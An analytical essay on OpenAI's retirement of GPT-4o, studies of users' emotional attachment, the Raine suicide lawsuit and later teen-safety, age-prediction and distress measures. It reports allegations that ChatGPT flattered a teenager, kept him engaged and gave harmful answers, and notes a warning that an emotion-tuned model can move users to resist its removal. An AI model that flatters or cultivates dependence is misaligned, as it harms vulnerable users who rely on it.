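OpenAI prepared more carefully the second time it retired GPT-4o. It used feedback from GPT-4o's users to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 more conversational by default, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A week later, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said the replacements were now good enough and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

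That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. OpenAI did not say which users it had counted, but 0.1 per cent of all 800 to 900 million weekly users would be 800,000 or more people. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to paying subscribers, so the share among people who could choose the model was higher. Measured against the 20 million subscribers that Turley had cited in August, it would be around 4 per cent. The true share was probably lower, since subscriptions may have grown and fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a week.

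Users had 15 days' notice. Customised chatbots that companies and universities had built on GPT-4o kept working until 3 April, about nine weeks after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The protest was larger than in August. Wu collected posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. Unlike in August, OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

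Some users had hoped to use the model through the API, the service for developers, where OpenAI had announced no changes. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that it had kept matched to ChatGPT's GPT-4o. The newest version left in the API dated from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes that users were used to.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days, or about nine weeks for business and university custom chatbots |
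| Reason given | A simpler product, with a router choosing the model | Better replacements, and 0.1 per cent of users choosing GPT-4o each day |
| Replacement | GPT-5, which many users found cold | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth and tone |
| Protest | Began within hours | Highest level in the eight months that Wu studied |
| Outcome | OpenAI promised to restore the model the next day, for paying users | No reversal |

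OpenAI kept Altman's promise to give notice, though two weeks is short for the "plenty" he promised. It has told individual users it will be clear about what is changing and when, but has not committed to a minimum notice period. Enterprise and university customers have a firmer arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, that lets them turn on selected older models for a limited transition period.

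OpenAI has been retiring models more quickly. It withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. OpenAI had designed GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o's users in mind, and anyone who had switched to it for that reason had to switch again.

### How strong the attachment is

OpenAI had some warning before the first attempt. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional engagement with ChatGPT. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the chats. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Most of these users triggered most classifiers rarely or never, but a small number triggered them in more than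 half of their conversations.

The team also received 4,076 survey responses in November 2024. One question asked whether people would be upset if ChatGPT's "personality" changed significantly. Both ordinary and heavy users appeared sensitive to such changes, heavy users slightly more so. OpenAI's researchers had already asked, then, about something close to what surprised Turley nine months later. The respondents were volunteers and the question did not concern a particular model, so the survey could not have predicted the size of the protest, but its results were still a good reason not to remove the default model overnight.

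In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less.

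This finding is easy to overstate. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not its length, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral one, so a warm manner may not be harmful in itself. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater emotional dependence than open-ended ones, so people can apparently come to depend on a chatbot without treating it as a companion.

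Neither study took a model away from anyone. Researchers have studied the effects of losing a model mainly through what people wrote afterwards. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user mourned an "emotional support cryptid" called Hugh, and another had lost a partner in a creative business.

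Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a campaign. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, against 14.9 per cent of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. The link with rights was strongest in posts that used words such as "forced", but only 31 posts did. These results show a correlation within posts, so they cannot establish that a choice of models would have prevented the protest.

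Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or quality, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. More posts called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility than called for access to the model.

Both studies describe campaigners, who may differ a lot from the people who quietly switched to GPT-5. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged nearly ten posts each. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts and has so far checked only how it classified the reasons, using one human coder and a sample of 200.

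A comparison with Replika, an app built for companionship, suggests that the reaction was milder than some of the quotations imply. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika users posting on Reddit after the app removed erotic role-play expressed more sadness and a more complete sense of loss than ChatGPT users did after the move to GPT-5. That makes sense, since most people do not use ChatGPT as a companion. But *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that those who do can grieve in much the same way.

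### Whether attachment is a reason to keep a model

One argument for keeping GPT-4o is that the people most attached to it may have had few others to turn to. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who warned of the danger of suddenly taking away something people already rely on for advice. Many users also had a practical complaint, unrelated to grief, that the replacement was worse for their work. But keeping the model would not have guaranteed attached users the same companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that 22 per cent of the discussions about models concerned companions that seemed to change even while the model version stayed the same.

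Others see the attachment as part of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, strong protest is poor evidence that GPT-4o was good for its users, for the same reason that thumbs-up ratings were poor evidence in April 2025. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour did not match what its makers intended, and said he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post.

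The case for withdrawal is stronger for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had documented faults in the model that could hurt the people attached to it. That argument doesn't apply to every well-loved model. People also get attached to things that are good for them, and the trial's results on the engaging voice are a reason not to treat warmth as a fault.

OpenAI did not make this argument when it retired the model. In its January announcement, it cited better replacements and low usage and did not mention danger to users. It should not have sold attached users access to GPT-4o for another six months, with only safety routing as protection, if it thought the model was bad for them. If it thought the model was safe enough, it could have given them more than 15 days' notice.

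Users' attachment to a model is a better reason to make its retirement predictable than to keep it indefinitely. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Setting a retirement date at launch would also help, because people would know from the start that the model was temporary. In August 2025, Heath asked Turley whether OpenAI would commit to a retirement schedule for future models, and Turley said that was "exactly what we're working through".

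## Protecting teenagers and people in distress

On 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after the GPT-5 launch, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in California that April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first case of its kind against OpenAI, though the chatbot company Character.AI already faced a similar one. A week after the suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out 120 days of changes, including parental controls and safety routing.

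### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began to confide in it. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that it drew him away from his family, gave him harmful answers and kept the conversation going when he was in danger. They blame deliberate design choices, including memory, flattery and a human-like manner.

They also blame two changes to the model's instructions. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI replaced that rule in May 2024 with an instruction to let users who raised the subject "feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care. The family says Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more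 than 300 by April. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer that November, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed "misuse", since its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the family had quoted Adam's chats selectively.

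Both sides could be right about the chats. A model can recommend help many times and still give dangerous answers in between, and 100 referrals is a modest number across the thousands of chats the family describes. The rise in Adam's use is weaker evidence than it looks, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have turned to the chatbot more whatever instructions it had been given. OpenAI's appeal to its terms is the least persuasive part of its defence, because a company that offers teenagers a chatbot for almost any subject should expect some of them to break those terms when they are desperate.

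The change of instructions is harder to judge, because a flat refusal cannot supply harmful detail but may leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. The family thinks OpenAI abandoned refusals because it wanted to keep people engaged. OpenAI has since tried to make the conversation safer without ending it. In a sample reply it published in October 2025, ChatGPT disputes a user's delusion, suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or the American crisis line 988, and then offers to keep talking.

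A San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with 12 others at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to prove that a defect caused harm but not that OpenAI was careless.

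In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported seven other suits, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her, alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions. By September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating chatbots' risks to children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that those eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They also object to its collection of children's data.

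### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI released parental controls on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can reduce sensitive content, set quiet hours, and turn off voice mode, image generation or saved memories. The parent can also stop OpenAI from using the teenager's chats to improve its models.

The alerts bear most directly on the Raine case, because the family alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline without anyone stepping in. If software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI would rather send some false alarms than stay silent, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental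 Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025). That seems the right choice for most families, though a false alarm could damage a teenager's trust, and an alert may do harm if the parents are causing the distress. The larger weakness is that the controls help only families who set them up.

In December 2025, OpenAI also added principles to the Model Spec for how its models should treat users under 18. Under these principles, the models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support from people offline, and avoid talking down to them or treating them as adults.

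Such rules are useful only if OpenAI can tell which users are under 18, and children can lie about their date of birth. OpenAI therefore began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. It says the prediction uses the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. Its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person discusses. The prediction can override a stated date of birth.

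Suspected minors get tighter limits on graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play, according to TestingCatalog. The limits also cover content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside company that verifies identity.

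Some adults objected to that remedy. One, quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI says that it never sees the image, that Persona tells it only whether the person is an adult, and that the data is deleted afterwards.

A hypothetical example shows why some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18. A cautious setting might miss 5 per cent of the minors and wrongly restrict 15 per cent of the adults. Five minors would then get the adult version and 135 adults would get the teen version, so more than half of the people in the teen version would be adults. A looser setting might miss 20 per cent of the minors and restrict 3 per cent of the adults. It would wrongly restrict 108 fewer adults but give 15 more minors the adult version. Across 800 million users,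 that would be 12 million more minors.

Mistaking an adult for a teenager is also easier to correct than the reverse, because a restricted adult has a reason to appeal, while a teenager with the adult version has a reason to keep quiet. This is a good argument for the cautious setting, provided that the appeal is quick and adults trust it.

### Adult mode

OpenAI defended age prediction partly as a way to give adults more freedom. In an announcement quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification*, the company said that identifying minors would let it "treat adults like adults". If it can't tell minors from adults, it has to either restrict everyone or expose children to material meant for adults.

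In October 2025, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica starting in December. That December, Simo said she expected adult mode to launch in the first quarter of 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

The argument for adult mode is that adults may lawfully read and write erotica, and a company that serves hundreds of millions of them should have a good reason to forbid it. Protecting children is a good reason only if OpenAI cannot keep them out. Adult mode would make each error in the example above more serious, because a minor whom the system missed could access sexual content as well as the ordinary adult version. Requiring proof of age from everyone who wants the feature would avoid most of that risk, but OpenAI would have to ask many more people for a selfie or identity document.

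Requiring proof of age would not address emotional reliance. The eight states that sued in October 2026 argue that OpenAI already uses flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT. Sexual or romantic conversation could deepen that dependence in adults too. The studies by OpenAI and MIT are a reason not to assume that it would, but neither tested erotica.

### Distressed users of any age

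By October 2025, ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during long sessions and offering crisis lines more widely. OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside specialists who advise the company. On 27 October it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users might be in distress.

The first two columns of figures below show the estimated share of weekly users and the number of people that represents, out of the 800 million who then used ChatGPT each week. The other columns give OpenAI's results for an updated GPT-5. "Undesired" answers fell short of OpenAI's written guidelines.

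| Sign | Weekly users | People | Fall in undesired answers, real use | Fall according to clinicians | Score on automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

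The groups overlap, so adding their numbers would count some people more than once. The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people with these problems would use a popular product anyway. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly because the conversations are rare and hard to detect. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false cases a week, equal to most of the estimated total for psychosis and mania. It could also miss people who hide their distress.

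The improvements are similarly uncertain. In real use and in the automated tests, OpenAI compared the update with the GPT-5 version of 15 August. The clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o, so their percentages measure improvement over a different model. OpenAI gave no absolute failure rate for real use. A 65 per cent fall could mean that bad answers went from 10 in 100 to 3.5, or from 1 in 100 to 0.35, and the difference matters when more than a million people are involved.

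The automated scores probably overstate how much the update improved the model. OpenAI built some of the new tests from cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its addendum on sensitive conversations. Suppose a model answers each of 100 hard questions well half the time, and testers keep only the 50 or so it got wrong. On a second try, the same model will get about half of those right without having improved. This effect could account for part of the rise from 27 to 92 per cent, but probably not all of it.

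The clinicians' ratings are better evidence. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found a substantial improvement. They agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which is respectable for a question on which professionals differ. But OpenAI recruited them from a network whose members also wrote ideal answers for the company, so their review was not independent.

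Outside studies from 2025 were less reassuring, though they did not test the October update. Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND led a study of how ChatGPT and two rivals answered questions about suicide. The chatbots generally avoided the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones, and McBain told Fortune (2025) that "we need some guardrails". Paoli (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* that Brown University researchers found language models systematically broke professional standards for mental health care. In the Stanford and MIT work, GPT-5 did better than its predecessor, so the models may have been improving while still falling short of what a therapist should do.

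One of the 33 coordinated suits concerns a death after the October update. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that his 15-year-old son Mathias told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts in March 2026, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Mathias died in April. The case will test whether the newer safeguards worked for him, though a single allegation is little evidence of how often ChatGPT fails.

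In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced that adult users would be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. This extends the idea behind the parental alerts to adults, but leaves the choice to them.

In May OpenAI described safety summaries, which are meant for cases where someone reveals their state of mind in one chat and asks a harmful question in another. A specialised model writes a short factual note about the earlier chat. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only for serious risks of suicide, self-harm or violence. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that performance in OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI again did not give the starting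 scores.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger. OpenAI's time limit reduces that risk.

### Growth and safety

Simo said she had seen the need for her mental health initiative as soon as she joined OpenAI. Paoli credits her with overseeing the introduction of parental controls. She started in August 2025, the same month as the Raine suit, so the lawsuit and her arrival may both have sped up the work. She admitted that new features produced new safety problems every week, and that "doing the right thing every single time is exceptionally hard" with so many users.

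Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month, OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week might be too attached to ChatGPT.

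Progress toward the daily-use target can come from helpful habits, such as asking for a recipe every evening, or from dependence. Retention measures have the same flaw. Nearly every consumer company sets goals like this, so the target does not show that Turley wanted people to become dependent. But the flattering update of April 2025 had already shown the danger. OpenAI could have paired the target with a limit on emotional reliance, so that growth from unhealthy use would count as a failure.

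OpenAI denies that it has to choose between growth and safety. Turley pointed to its subscription model, and Simo said the company had the culture and priorities to deal with risks "up-front". When OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist reportedly left in July 2026 and wasn't replaced, the company told Pearl that several research teams shared responsibility for ethics (*OpenAI's Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn't Replaced*, 2026).

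The best evidence for OpenAI's position comes from its tests of safety summaries, in which users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. Some protections may therefore barely reduce the company's popularity. But safety summaries affect only rare conversations. Safety and popularity are more likely to conflict over changes that everyone notices, such as making the chatbot less eager to please, and Turley's message suggests that OpenAI did see a downside to such changes.
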